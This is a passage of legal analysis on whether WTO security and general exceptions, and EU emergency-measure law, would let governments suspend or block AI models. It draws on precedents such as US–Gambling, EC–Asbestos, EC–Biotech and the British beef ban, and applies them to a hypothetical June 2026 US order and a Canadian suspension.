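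When the harm comes from criminals or from the system itself, the obstacle is the phrase "in international relations". The other requirements would cause little trouble, because the panel in the Russian case called protecting people from outside threats and keeping order essential interests, and stopping a system is an obvious way to protect people from it.

A precautionary suspension may also come too early for the exception. A regulator may suspend a model because tests show that it could help someone make a weapon, even though nobody has tried to use it that way. "Latent armed conflict" covers a war that has not broken out, but there is no similar allowance for a dangerous ability that nobody has used. The exception can therefore cover the suspension only if some other qualifying emergency is already under way.

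### Uranium, arms and military supply

The remaining headings of paragraph (b) do not require an emergency, so they could in principle support action in peacetime, but only action on the subjects they cover.

The exception for fissionable materials is narrow. If a model gave usable help with enriching uranium, a government could argue that suspending it "relates to" those materials. The Russian panel understood that phrase to require a close and genuine connection between the measure and its aim. An order blocking only that help would probably meet this test, but an order shutting down the whole model would be harder to defend. The exception would not cover suspending a model because it helped someone make a virus, although such a virus could kill as many people as a bomb.

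The GATT heading on arms concerns trade in arms and in "other goods and materials", so it might cover downloaded weights but not a hosted model. The GATS has no equivalent. Arms are still a more tempting comparison, particularly after David Sacks described the jailbroken Fable 5 as an operable cyber weapon.

The remaining exception, for military supply, covers both goods and services. A government that stopped a company from running a model for a foreign army would have a good claim to it under the GATS, which does not specify whose army must be supplied. But the service must be supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of" provisioning an army, so the exception would be harder to apply to a public chatbot, since most of its customers are not soldiers.

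China's complaint about American chip controls is the dispute most likely to test this heading. The rule China challenged, issued in October 2022, restricts sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment, along with related software and technology. It also covers some products made outside the United States with American technology. China brought claims under the agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property, and had widened its complaint three times by January 2025.

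*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) sets out China's argument that US export controls on chips aim to hold back its civilian technology and preserve an American lead. China counts about 2,800 items on the US control list, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements on weapons. The United States replies that the chips would support China's military modernisation, and it has invoked the security exceptions. No panel had begun work when Jaffe wrote. Jaffe considers it a surprisingly close call whether the controls breach the GATT, and also whether Article XXI would excuse them.

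The closest historical case favours the United States. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint. USTR treats that decision as an agreement that the clause is self-judging. But the panel in the Russian case surveyed seventy years of statements by GATT and WTO members and found no common understanding of the clause.

Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, argue that peacetime export controls belong under the military supply exception, though its wording is out of date. They derive from it a "purpose test", which requires the state to prove that the goods it restricts are traded for military use. China can argue that companies buy most of these chips for ordinary computing. The United States can stress the word "indirectly", since a chip in a commercial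 data centre may end up being used for the army's work.

A state can also refuse to disclose its intelligence under paragraph (a), and Svetlicinii and Su worry that a relaxed standard of proof would allow protectionism. American officials have made this worry more plausible. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called leadership in computing technologies, including AI, a "national security imperative", which sounds as much like an economic goal as a military one.

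The purpose test would be at least as hard to meet for a general-purpose model as for chips. Before licensing a chip sale, officials can investigate the company that is buying. A model has millions of users, and civilians and soldiers use the same subscription. An order cutting off named military customers would meet the test, but one cutting off all users because some might be soldiers probably would not, unless the state showed that it could not tell soldiers from other users.

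### The June 2026 order under the test

The United States would need an exception only if the June order had breached a commitment. If Britain proved a breach of national treatment because a London company that builds on Claude had lost its American clients, the case would depend on whether Article XIV bis of the GATS excused the breach.

The United States would first argue that no panel may review the matter. If the panel disagreed, the United States would have to choose a heading of the security exception. One of the regulations cited in Lutnick's letter concerns foreign military intelligence services, which suggests the heading for military supply. But the letter covered every foreigner everywhere, and few of them were buying the service for an army, so the United States would have to rely on the heading for an emergency in international relations.

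The government could point to three possible emergencies. The jailbreak is the weakest, because Amazon's researchers found it and the government has not linked it to any state. Rivalry with China is somewhat stronger, especially if the government could prove the anonymous claim that a group linked to Beijing had gained access to Mythos 5. But the two countries have working embassies and trade heavily, so their relations are not obviously near a breakdown, and the panel on Hong Kong refused to find one between them.

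The third candidate is a war elsewhere, such as the one in Ukraine, which a panel has already accepted as an emergency for Russia. Washington could argue that Russian military intelligence, one of the services the cited regulation covers, might use the model to attack Ukraine's supporters. The blog post on the steel reports raised the question of how that dispute would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. The war would be a good choice for an American lawyer defending the June order.

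If the United States relied on the war as its emergency, the harder task would be to explain the threat and link the order to the war. The lack of reasons in the letter would not defeat its defense, because Russia succeeded even though it also explained itself late and badly. But Russia's war was on its own border. An order about a software flaw is much further from armed conflict, so the United States would have to describe the threat in some detail.

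The link to a distant war is also more plausible for some parts of the worldwide cut-off than for others. Attackers disguise their location, so blocking customers well beyond Russia is not implausible. Blocking the UK's AI Security Institute or Anthropic's own foreign engineers is much less plausible. A panel that examined each restriction separately, as the Saudi panel did, could accept the first and reject the others.

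The United States would probably lose if it relied on the jailbreak alone, but it would probably succeed in defending part of the order if it relied on a war. A narrower letter that named the hostile services and the ability they might exploit would have had a much better chance. The United States would also have had to notify the Council for Trade in Services of the measure, and again when it ended.

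### Newer clauses with a different list, or none

Several later trade agreements depart from the 1947 wording. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada does not list the circumstances in which its security exception applies. Its Article 32.2 lets a party apply measures it considers necessary for "the protection of its own essential security interests", and the CPTPP uses the same wording. If Canada complained under the North American agreement that its citizens had lost access to Fable 5, the United States would not have to prove an emergency or say which category of exception applied. A tribunal could perhaps still ask whether the United States had acted in good faith, but it would have no objective condition to check.

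Under the security exceptions, a government could lawfully stop an AI model that criminals were abusing or one that was causing damage on its own, even before anyone had suffered harm. The risk is that it could just as easily cite security to protect a domestic AI company.

The trade agreement between Canada and the EU keeps the list but updates the heading on military supply. The heading now covers services, technology and "economic activities" as well as goods, and includes supply to other security establishments as well as armies. A hosted model that a foreign spy agency had bought would fit this wording better than the GATS wording.

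The security exception in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which links China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and ten South-East Asian states, is broader in ways that suit AI. Article 17.13 covers action "taken in time of national emergency" as well as emergencies in international relations. It also covers action to protect critical public infrastructure, including communications, power and water, whether the owner is public or private. A member government could block a model that criminals were using against the electricity grid without being in a dispute with another state, and the infrastructure clause would let it act before an attack.

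This protection holds only for claims under that agreement. Malaysia could cite it if Malaysia blocked a Chinese model and China objected, but not if it blocked an American model and the United States objected. China could also avoid the clause by taking its complaint to the WTO, where the 1947 list still applies.

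## Exceptions for public order, health and safety

A government that blocks an AI model because criminals are abusing it or tests show that it is dangerous often cannot point to an emergency in international relations. It can instead rely on the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT for goods and Article XIV of the GATS for services. These exceptions cover peacetime dangers, including those that do not come from another state, but a panel reviews the measure in full and decides for itself whether it was necessary.

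In *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Shang and Du expect disputes over restrictions on foreign AI to depend on whether an exception applies. Such a dispute is more likely over a long suspension, or one that singles out a country, than over a short block like those on Grok.

### How the exceptions work

The defending state must first show that its measure serves an aim on the article's list and is closely enough connected to that aim. For most of the aims relevant to AI, this means that the measure must be "necessary". The state must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. It may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

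Three aims in the GATS list could cover an AI suspension:

- protecting public morals or maintaining public order, where public order requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society;
- protecting human, animal or plant life or health;
- securing compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with WTO rules, including laws on fraud, privacy and safety.

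The GATT list is similar but leaves out public order.

States that invoke these exceptions seldom fail because of the aim they chose. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a study of how the GATS exceptions apply to rules on data and algorithms, notes that WTO adjudicators have accepted censorship, animal welfare, the digital divide and money laundering as matters of public morals. The US defence of the Inflation Reduction Act is a rare case that failed on this ground.

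The necessity test is harder to pass. The WTO's Appellate Body set out its steps in *US–Gambling* (2005):

1. The panel judges how important the interest is.
2. It judges how much the measure contributes to protecting that interest.
3. It judges how much the measure restricts trade.
4. It compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives, giving the state more room the more important the interest is.

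A necessary measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. The defending state has to prove this, but it only has to rule out the alternatives that the complaining state names, by showing that they were not reasonably available. An alternative does not count if it exists only in theory, costs too much, is technically too difficult or gives people less protection than the defending state has chosen. The last condition helps regulators most, because each state sets its own level of protection and a panel may not tell it to accept more risk.

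### *US–Gambling*

Companies in Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, took bets from Americans over the internet. Three US federal statutes, the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act, made this a crime. Antigua brought a complaint in 2003, arguing that the United States had opened its market for "other recreational services" and that gambling was one of them. The United States said it had never meant to include gambling, but the panel and the Appellate Body held that its schedule covered it.

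The United States also argued that its statutes were not quotas, since they contained no numbers. The Appellate Body replied that zero is a quantity, so a total ban on a service in an open sector is a quota of zero. It cited 1993 negotiating guidelines that gave a nationality requirement for suppliers as an example of a measure equivalent to a zero quota. Regan (2007), in *A Gambling Paradox*, argues that a ban that applies regardless of where the supplier comes from is not a quota. Under Regan's reading, a state that banned a dangerous class of AI systems would not have to plead an exception, but the Appellate Body's reading remains the leading authority.

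The United States won on necessity. Its stated concerns were money laundering, fraud, organised crime, underage gambling and harm to health, and the panel found evidence linking remote gambling to all of them except organised crime. The panel accepted that the speed, volume, international reach and anonymity of remote betting made strict controls reasonable. It still ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua before banning the service. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the outcome of negotiations is uncertain, so they cannot be compared with a ban. Antigua had named no other alternative that the panel accepted, so the ban was necessary. A state that has to stop an AI service quickly therefore does not have to negotiate with the developer's government first.

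The defence failed at the opening clause. The United States had claimed that it banned remote betting by all companies, foreign or American. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online across state lines. The United States answered that this later civil statute could not have implicitly repealed criminal laws. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body let its finding stand. Neither decided whether the act allowed such betting. The United States lost because it had to prove that it treated foreign and American companies alike, and the ambiguity in its law prevented it from doing so.

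The Appellate Body rejected a second challenge to the ban, in a ruling that matters just as much for regulators. Antigua had shown that US prosecutors had pursued an Antiguan operator but apparently not three American ones. The Appellate Body held that so few cases prove nothing without evidence about the number of suppliers, the overall pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not pursuing particular companies.

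The United States never opened its market and instead moved to withdraw its commitment on gambling. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations worth $21 million a year.

### Asbestos and old tyres

In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos, which took effect in 1997 with narrow exceptions. Canada, a large exporter, argued that France could have protected workers through "controlled use", meaning rules on how they handled the material. The Appellate Body disagreed because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use would have let some of that spread continue, especially among builders and people doing repairs at home.

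The ruling also made it easier for states to supply evidence. A state does not have to quantify the risk, and it may rely in good faith on qualified and respected scientists who hold a minority view. It may also ban a highly dangerous product while leaving a less dangerous substitute on sale, so France did not have to prove that the replacement fibres were harmless.

A good health case can still fail, as it did for Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres. Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones, and heaps of waste tyres catch fire and collect water where dengue-spreading mosquitoes breed. When the EU complained, the Appellate Body accepted that a ban could be necessary if it contributed materially to its aim, even though the benefits would take years to appear and nobody could measure them precisely. The EU suggested better collection and disposal of waste tyres, but these measures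 could not replace the ban because Brazil was already doing some of this, and burning or burying tyres carried risks of its own.

Brazil lost because its ban on imported retreaded tyres had exceptions. Brazil exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR after a tribunal of the bloc ruled against it, and its courts let some companies import used tyres for retreading in Brazil. The panel had accepted the MERCOSUR exemption as long as few tyres came through it. USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* records that the Appellate Body reversed this in December 2007. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Appellate Body held that a panel must judge discrimination in the light of the measure's objective. Obeying a trade tribunal was a reasonable motive for the exemption, but it was unrelated to the ban's aim of reducing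 mosquito-borne disease.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The general exceptions have no special rule for a state that suspects a danger but cannot yet demonstrate it. Two agreements on goods do have rules for urgent action or missing evidence.

Article 5.7 of the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, lets a state adopt a provisional measure if it meets four conditions:

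1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The state bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available, including from international organisations and from other states' measures.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The state has to meet all four conditions. In a dispute over Japan's testing of imported fruit, the Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that almost four years without a proper review was too long, since the missing information was fairly easy to collect. In a later case about Japanese controls on apples, it said that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Disagreement or remaining doubt among scientists does not by itself make the evidence insufficient.

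An AI regulator could easily work with these conditions, but the SPS Agreement covers only protection against pests and diseases, and against additives, contaminants and toxins in food and feed. It is also one of the WTO's agreements on goods, so it would not cover a block on a hosted chatbot, even if the chatbot explained how to spread a crop disease.

Article 2.10 of the TBT Agreement provides an urgent procedure for product rules. A state normally has to publish a proposed rule, notify the other members and give them time to comment, for which the TBT Committee recommends at least 60 days. It may skip these steps and bring the rule into force at once when urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security "arise or threaten to ...". It must still notify the other members and explain the urgency, and it must accept their written comments afterwards and take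 them into account.

The words "threaten to arise" would cover a newly discovered flaw in the software of household robots. However, the procedure only allows the state to skip notice and consultation. The rule must still restrict trade no more than safety requires, and the state may not keep it once the circumstances that led to it no longer exist.

*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that governments have already begun notifying AI rules to the TBT Committee, though how far the TBT Agreement covers AI remains unsettled. A hosted model is a service, so the agreement does not cover it, and the GATS has neither a clause on provisional measures nor an urgent procedure for safety rules. A government that blocks a hosted model early must therefore defend the block under GATS Article XIV with whatever evidence it has.

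### The European moratorium on modified crops

The nearest precedent for a moratorium on a new technology is *EC–Biotech*, the dispute over genetically modified crops. EU law in the 1990s required approval for each modified crop before anyone could sell it. In June 1999 five member states announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Approvals then stopped, although no law imposed a moratorium and the EU denied throughout the case that one existed. Six member states also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved, using the national "safeguards" that EU law allows.

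The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in May 2003. According to the WTO (2006), the panel found that a general moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay, in breach of the SPS Agreement. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products. The national bans broke the rules as well, because none was based on a proper risk assessment.

According to Oliva and Zarrilli's analysis for UNCTAD, *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (2007), the panel understood undue delay as an unjustifiable loss of time and cared more about the reason for a delay than its length. A regulator may take as long as it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its requirements. The panel did not find undue delay even for an application for a modified potato that had been pending for more than seven years.

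The EU's general reasons did not convince the panel. If the existing law was inadequate because it had no rules on labelling and tracing, the EU could have approved crops on condition that sellers labelled and traced them. The EU also cited evolving science and the need for caution. The panel accepted that a regulator may be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, since otherwise caution could excuse any delay. Incomplete science did not prevent the EU from deciding on an application.

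The panel held that the moratorium was a way of running the approval procedure, not an SPS measure in itself. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho, points out that the panel therefore did not have to decide whether the moratorium needed a scientific basis. The EU lost because it had left applications undecided, so the ruling does not establish that a moratorium on a new technology is unlawful in itself.

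The national bans failed for a different reason. The EU defended them as provisional measures under Article 5.7, but its own scientific committees had already assessed the crops and found them safe. There was therefore enough evidence for a risk assessment, so the bans did not meet the first condition. Each government needed an assessment that supported its ban, and none had one.

In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn criticise the panel for giving too little weight to the reasons for reassessing the risks, since other scientists had questioned the first assessments. They concede that this was a hard case for deference, because the EU's lawyers had to persuade a panel that their own colleagues' scientific judgement was inadequate. They also point out that companies hold much of the information about the risks of their products, and a WTO panel cannot summon a company to testify. Both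 difficulties would recur with AI. A ministry that banned a model after its own government's testing institute had cleared it would be at a disadvantage in a dispute, and the panel would know less about the model than its developer did.

The precedent is somewhat weaker than it looks. In a 2008 dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body held that new scientific developments can make evidence insufficient even after a regulator has found it sufficient. Howse and Horn expected that decision to make the panel's approach less important.

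The ruling also had little practical effect. The panel took three years to produce a report of more than a thousand pages, and the EU had already resumed approvals in 2004. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that the European Commission called the decision obsolete. The EU did not appeal.

For AI, the case is most relevant to a state that requires a licence for each new frontier model and then stops granting them. The SPS Agreement would not apply, but the GATS similarly requires a state to give applicants a decision within a reasonable time in sectors it has opened. A state that wants a moratorium would do better to pass one openly, with reasons and a review date, than to let applications pile up. It would probably then have to defend the moratorium as a quota of zero, but it could argue about the danger of the models instead of having to justify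 a delay.

### Whether states already have a duty to act

The EU also claimed in the crops case that precaution had become a general principle of international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the same claim in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI. They accept that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction and that most experts who warn of it do not call it probable. But under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm, and they argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment to any threat to human existence. They base the duty to act on human rights law, which requires states to protect the right to life.

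The weak point is the precautionary principle's uncertain status in international law. *European Communities* (WTO, 2006), the panel report in the crops case, noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, that most of the treaties using it concerned the environment, and that its exact content was still in question. The panel declined to settle the matter, as the Appellate Body had in 1998. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but its opinion concerned seabed mining, and extending the principle from there to software is a long step.

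The argument from the right to life is stronger because it does not depend on the legal status of the precautionary principle. The United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private parties. Under that standard, it would be hard to defend a government that knew a model was helping people make a lethal virus and did nothing. The duty is less clear for extinction, because experts cannot estimate its likelihood. The duty also does not require a particular measure, so a government could meet it with testing or filters rather than a suspension. China, which has some of the leading developers, has never ratified the covenant that the committee supervises.

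Even a firm duty of precaution would not override trade rules. If precaution were a general principle binding on every WTO member, a panel would have to take it into account when interpreting the exceptions. But the Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle is not written into the SPS Agreement as a ground for excusing measures that otherwise break it. A state defending an AI suspension can make more use of the same ruling's advice that panels should remember that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when people could die. The state can cite this advice when the panel weighs the importance of its aim, whether or not it had a duty to act.

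### Suspending a model on results the state cannot publish

Suppose Canada's AI safety institute tests an American chatbot and finds it can talk a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The government blocks the chatbot and publishes a short notice, but keeps the transcripts secret because they would teach readers the method. Two years later the block is still in force, and the United States complains. Suppose also that Canada has opened its market for the service and the trade panel treats the block as a breach.

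Canada should plead the protection of human life. The Appellate Body treats that interest as vital in the highest degree, and the GATS does not require it to meet the threshold for public order. Public order would be the better ground if the danger were an attack on banks or power stations. For sexual deepfakes like those that led to the Grok blocks, a state could plead public morals or the enforcement of its privacy laws. Pleading the enforcement of a safety law works only if the state has such a law and the developer has broken it.

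The evidence would have to show that the chatbot gives dangerous help and that blocking it makes people safer. Canada would not need to calculate the chance of an attack, since France did not have to quantify the risk from asbestos. It would need to show what help the chatbot gives beyond that available from search engines or other models. The June order was poorly supported on this point, since less capable models could do the same. If Canadians could get the same help from a free downloadable model, the block would do little for safety. Canada could reply, as Brazil did about tyres, that one measure within a larger policy may still be necessary, but it would then have to show that it was also acting against the other models.

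Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it appears, because WTO rules let a state submit evidence in confidence, with a public summary if another member asks for one. The American government would see the results, but the developer could probably have told it about them already. If Canada refused to produce them, a panel could draw adverse inferences, as the Appellate Body held in a 1999 case about aircraft subsidies. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* advises panels, which have little technical expertise, not to redo a government's assessment and to use expert advice with care. A dated report that recorded the test method, the success rate and the comparison with other models would therefore help Canada greatly.

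The United States would then name less restrictive alternatives, most obviously a filter that blocks questions about viruses and leaves the rest of the service running. Fable 5 came back with such a filter. Canada could answer that a regulator cannot build one, and that none existed on the day of the block. That is a good answer for the first weeks, but after two years Canada would need evidence that the filter still failed, or that even rare failures were too many for a virus that could kill thousands of people. A suspension that was necessary at first can therefore become unnecessary when the developer fixes the flaw.

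The United States could also suggest limiting the chatbot to approved hospitals, universities and companies, as it did when it released Mythos 5 to listed organisations. Canada would find this hard to argue against, because vetted access keeps most of the protection and restores some of the trade. It could best reply that vetting thousands of organisations would be prohibitively expensive, or that the developer had not offered a restricted version.

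Identity checks for all users might deter some people and help the police afterwards, but they would not stop a person with a clean record or a stolen passport from getting the instructions. If Canada had chosen to prevent such access and not merely to punish misuse, identity checks would protect people less well than the block.

A developer's promise to regulate itself would probably not count as an alternative either. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* predicts that panels will treat industry standards and private certification as additions to government rules, at least until they become more reliable.

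Canada's defence would be weakest if a comparable Canadian chatbot had stayed online. This would first make it harder to show that the suspension was necessary. If Canada relied on a filter to make its own chatbot safe, the panel would infer that a filter could have worked for the American one. If it did nothing about its own chatbot, it could hardly claim that it had chosen to tolerate no risk. The Canadian chatbot would also hurt Canada under the opening clause, as the horse-racing act hurt the United States, which lost over a doubt about one kind of betting. Canada would be in a worse position than the United States if its chatbot plainly gave the same dangerous answers as the American one.

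Canada could still win if the chatbot it left online were safer, just as France was free to leave safer fibres on sale. But it would need to have run the same tests on both chatbots, preferably before it signed the order. It could also say that it had not yet dealt with the Canadian company, since the Appellate Body refused to infer discrimination from a handful of cases. That excuse might work for a few weeks but not for two years, and it suits a general law better than an order naming one foreign product. Exempting models from friendly countries would repeat Brazil's mistake unless the exemption depended on a safety test.

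Fair procedure also matters. In a 1998 dispute over American rules on shrimp fishing, the Appellate Body found the US process arbitrary partly because it gave exporting countries no hearing or written reasons. Canada should therefore tell the developer what the tests found and what would end the block, and hear its reply, after imposing the block if there is no time before. Lutnick's June letter did none of this. It also sorted users by nationality, although an American could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. The United States would therefore have had much more trouble defending the letter under the general exceptions than under the security exceptions.

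## EU emergency measures for food, crops and consumer products

A state that blocks a product under the WTO's exceptions acts alone and may have to defend itself before a panel years later. The European Union has a quicker arrangement for its member states. EU law lets the European Commission and national governments stop a dangerous product, and a common body then decides on national bans. The EU has used these powers against beef, animal feed, seeds and sofas, leaving a long record of how emergency bans start and end.

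### The procedure for food

Article 50 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, sets up an alert network between the Commission, the member states and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the EU scientific advice (EUR-Lex, 2021). A government that urgently restricts a food to protect health must immediately notify the Commission and explain why, and the Commission forwards the notice to the network. Non-EU countries can join by agreement if they share information in return and keep it confidential.

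Article 53 sets two conditions for an EU-wide measure. It must be "evident" that a food or feed is likely to pose a serious risk to human health, animal health or the environment, and the member states concerned must be unable to contain the risk satisfactorily. The Commission must then act at once. It can suspend the sale or use of the product, suspend imports from all or part of a non-EU country, or attach conditions such as testing.

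The Commission normally submits a draft measure to a committee of national representatives first. In an emergency it can act before the committee meets, as long as it consults the member state concerned and informs the others. Within 10 working days, it must use the committee procedure to confirm, amend, extend or revoke the measure, and it must publish its reasons without delay.

Article 53 sets no maximum duration for emergency measures. Two weeks after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the Commission required radiation tests on food from the affected part of Japan. It lifted the last of these conditions in August 2023.

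Under Article 54, a member state that wants emergency measures must first officially inform the Commission that they are needed. If the Commission has not acted, the state may adopt its own interim measures and must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then has 10 working days to put the matter to the committee, and the state may keep its measures until the EU adopts its own. The regulation sets no deadline for the EU's decision, which later benefited governments opposed to genetically modified crops.

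### The ban on British beef

The best-known EU emergency ban predates this regulation and was based on two veterinary directives. On 20 March 1996, scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of the cause but thought exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease, was the most likely explanation. Several member states and other countries immediately banned British cattle or beef. On 22 March, the EU's own veterinary scientists said that nobody could prove that BSE passed to humans. They recommended stricter rules on deboning meat and on animal feed, not a general export ban.

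Five days later, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 March 1996 on emergency measures* (1996) went further and barred the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, beef and many products made from cattle to any country. The decision described the ban as temporary and provided for an inspection in Britain within weeks, followed by a review. It required the British government to report every two weeks and the other member states to align their own bans with the decision.

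The United Kingdom sued in May 1996, and in July the European Court of Justice refused to suspend the ban while the case ran. The British government argued that BSE had been around since 1986, that its own controls were working and that the Commission could have chosen something milder, such as an EU-wide ban on selling meat from older British cattle. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the Court rejected these arguments. It held that an old disease could justify new emergency measures because the scientists' announcement had turned a theoretical link to human illness into a real possibility. It also held that EU institutions need not wait for full proof when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain. The Court would have struck the ban down only if it had been manifestly inappropriate.

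Two other parts of the judgment bear on AI suspensions. The Court accepted that an urgent decision can come with shorter reasons than an ordinary one, because less time is available. It also accepted a ban on exports to the whole world, since beef sent abroad might otherwise return to the EU in another form. The US order of June 2026 likewise cut off supply at the source. But the beef ban singled out Britain because 99.7 per cent of confirmed BSE cases had occurred there, whereas the nationality test in Lutnick's letter had no such link to the danger.

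The scientists' suspicion proved right, and more than 170 people in Britain have died of the variant disease. Lifting the ban took far longer than imposing it. John Major's government obstructed EU business for a month until EU leaders agreed at a summit in Florence in June 1996 on conditions for lifting the ban in stages. In March 1998 the Council, where national ministers meet, cleared beef from certified herds in Northern Ireland, according to a later judgment on BAILII, a legal database. France kept its market closed after the EU reopened trade, and lost in court in 2001. The EU lifted the last special restrictions on British beef only in 2006.

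In July 1997 the Commission decided to prohibit the riskiest parts of cattle, such as brains and spinal cords, across the EU, but the start date was repeatedly postponed. Britain meanwhile imposed its own ban on imports of cattle heads from other member states, and in December 2000 the European Court of Justice upheld it as an interim measure (*The United Kingdom may prohibit imports of bovine heads*, 2000).

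### How much evidence the precautionary principle requires

In December 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The worry was that bacteria would become resistant in animals, spread to people and make related hospital drugs useless. One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case. The Council banned virginiamycin even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that it posed no immediate risk.

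Pfizer sued and asked for a suspension of the ban in the meantime. The president of the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, refused in June 1999 because economic interests could not outweigh public health. In September 2002 the court upheld the ban itself. Its judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, is still the fullest account of what the precautionary principle means in EU law:

- An authority does not have to prove that the risk is real, but it may not act on a purely hypothetical one. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern.
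- The authority decides how much risk is unacceptable, though it may not demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product has none.
- Independent experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. If a full assessment is impossible, the authority may still act at very short notice.
- The authority may depart from its advisers' opinion if it gives reasons of comparable scientific quality.

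The article *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance* criticises the court for applying its own requirements leniently. The criticism seems fair. The court demanded a thorough assessment, yet it let the Council overrule the committee responsible for making one and checked only for manifest errors. But a stricter court would have made it much harder to act on antibiotic resistance before patients started dying of it.

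Ferri (2025), in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, notes that the EU treaties never define an emergency, and argues that precaution could matter most at the early stage, when people believe a serious risk exists but science has not confirmed it. A newly found dangerous ability in an AI model would be at that stage. Under the *Pfizer* standard, a repeatable test in which a model helped a beginner make a toxin would probably be enough for a first ban. A general fear that larger models will be dangerous, without test results to support it, would probably count as hypothetical.

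### The national bans on MON 810 maize

Precaution justifies fewer restrictions once a product has passed a safety review. In April 1998 the Commission authorised MON 810, a maize that the American company Monsanto had modified to resist insects. France and Italy later banned farmers from growing it and described the bans as urgent.

France suspended the use of the seed on 5 December 2007 and banned planting on 7 February 2008. The French government told the Court that it had notified the Commission of the December order on 9 February, two months late. eFeedLink (2011), a trade publication, reports that in 2008 EFSA found no new scientific evidence in the French file, but that France kept the ban. Monsanto and several seed companies sued.

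In *Monsanto and Others* (2011), the European Court of Justice held that a state taking an emergency measure against an authorised crop must inform the Commission by the time it adopts the measure. The state must also show urgency and a significant risk that clearly endangers health or the environment. The evidence must be new and based on reliable scientific data, and the risk assessment must be as complete as the circumstances permit. Until the EU has decided on the measure, national courts check whether the state has met these conditions.

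Italy followed the procedure more carefully. In April 2013 it asked the Commission for an EU-wide ban on growing MON 810 maize, and the Commission replied on 17 May that it saw no urgency. Italy imposed its own ban on 12 July, and in September EFSA found nothing new in the Italian studies. The Commission informed the committee of the ban but never gave it a draft decision to vote on, so the EU never ruled on the ban. Italian prosecutors meanwhile charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers with growing the maize.

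The farmers argued that the ban was illegal, and the Italian court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. *Fidenato and Others* (2017) held that a member state may act even after the Commission has refused to, and may keep or renew its ban for as long as the EU takes no decision. But the state cannot rely on the precautionary principle alone, because the law on modified food requires a risk that is "evident" and "serious". The Court explained that the standard is higher because these products have already gone through a safety assessment, whereas the general principle also covers foods that nobody has assessed.

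The same reasoning would make sense for AI. A government that has tested and approved a model should need new evidence to stop it, and could justify a pause on weaker grounds if nobody has examined the model. But a crop's safety review may stay valid for years, while one new jailbreak can overturn a model's test results overnight, so new evidence against a model would often be easy to find.

The rulings did little to change what farmers could plant. France's highest administrative court annulled the French ban in November 2011 and its replacement in August 2013, and both times the government issued a new ban before the next spring sowing. The governments' real objection was political, since many of their voters did not want modified crops. In 2015 the EU accepted this and began to let member states ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to claim an emergency.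 Seventeen countries used the option, including France and Italy.

### Where the national clauses come from

These interim national powers, the EU's own kind of safeguard, are based on Article 114(10) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In appropriate cases, the article requires EU laws that replace national rules with common ones to let member states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons such as health or public security, subject to an EU control procedure.

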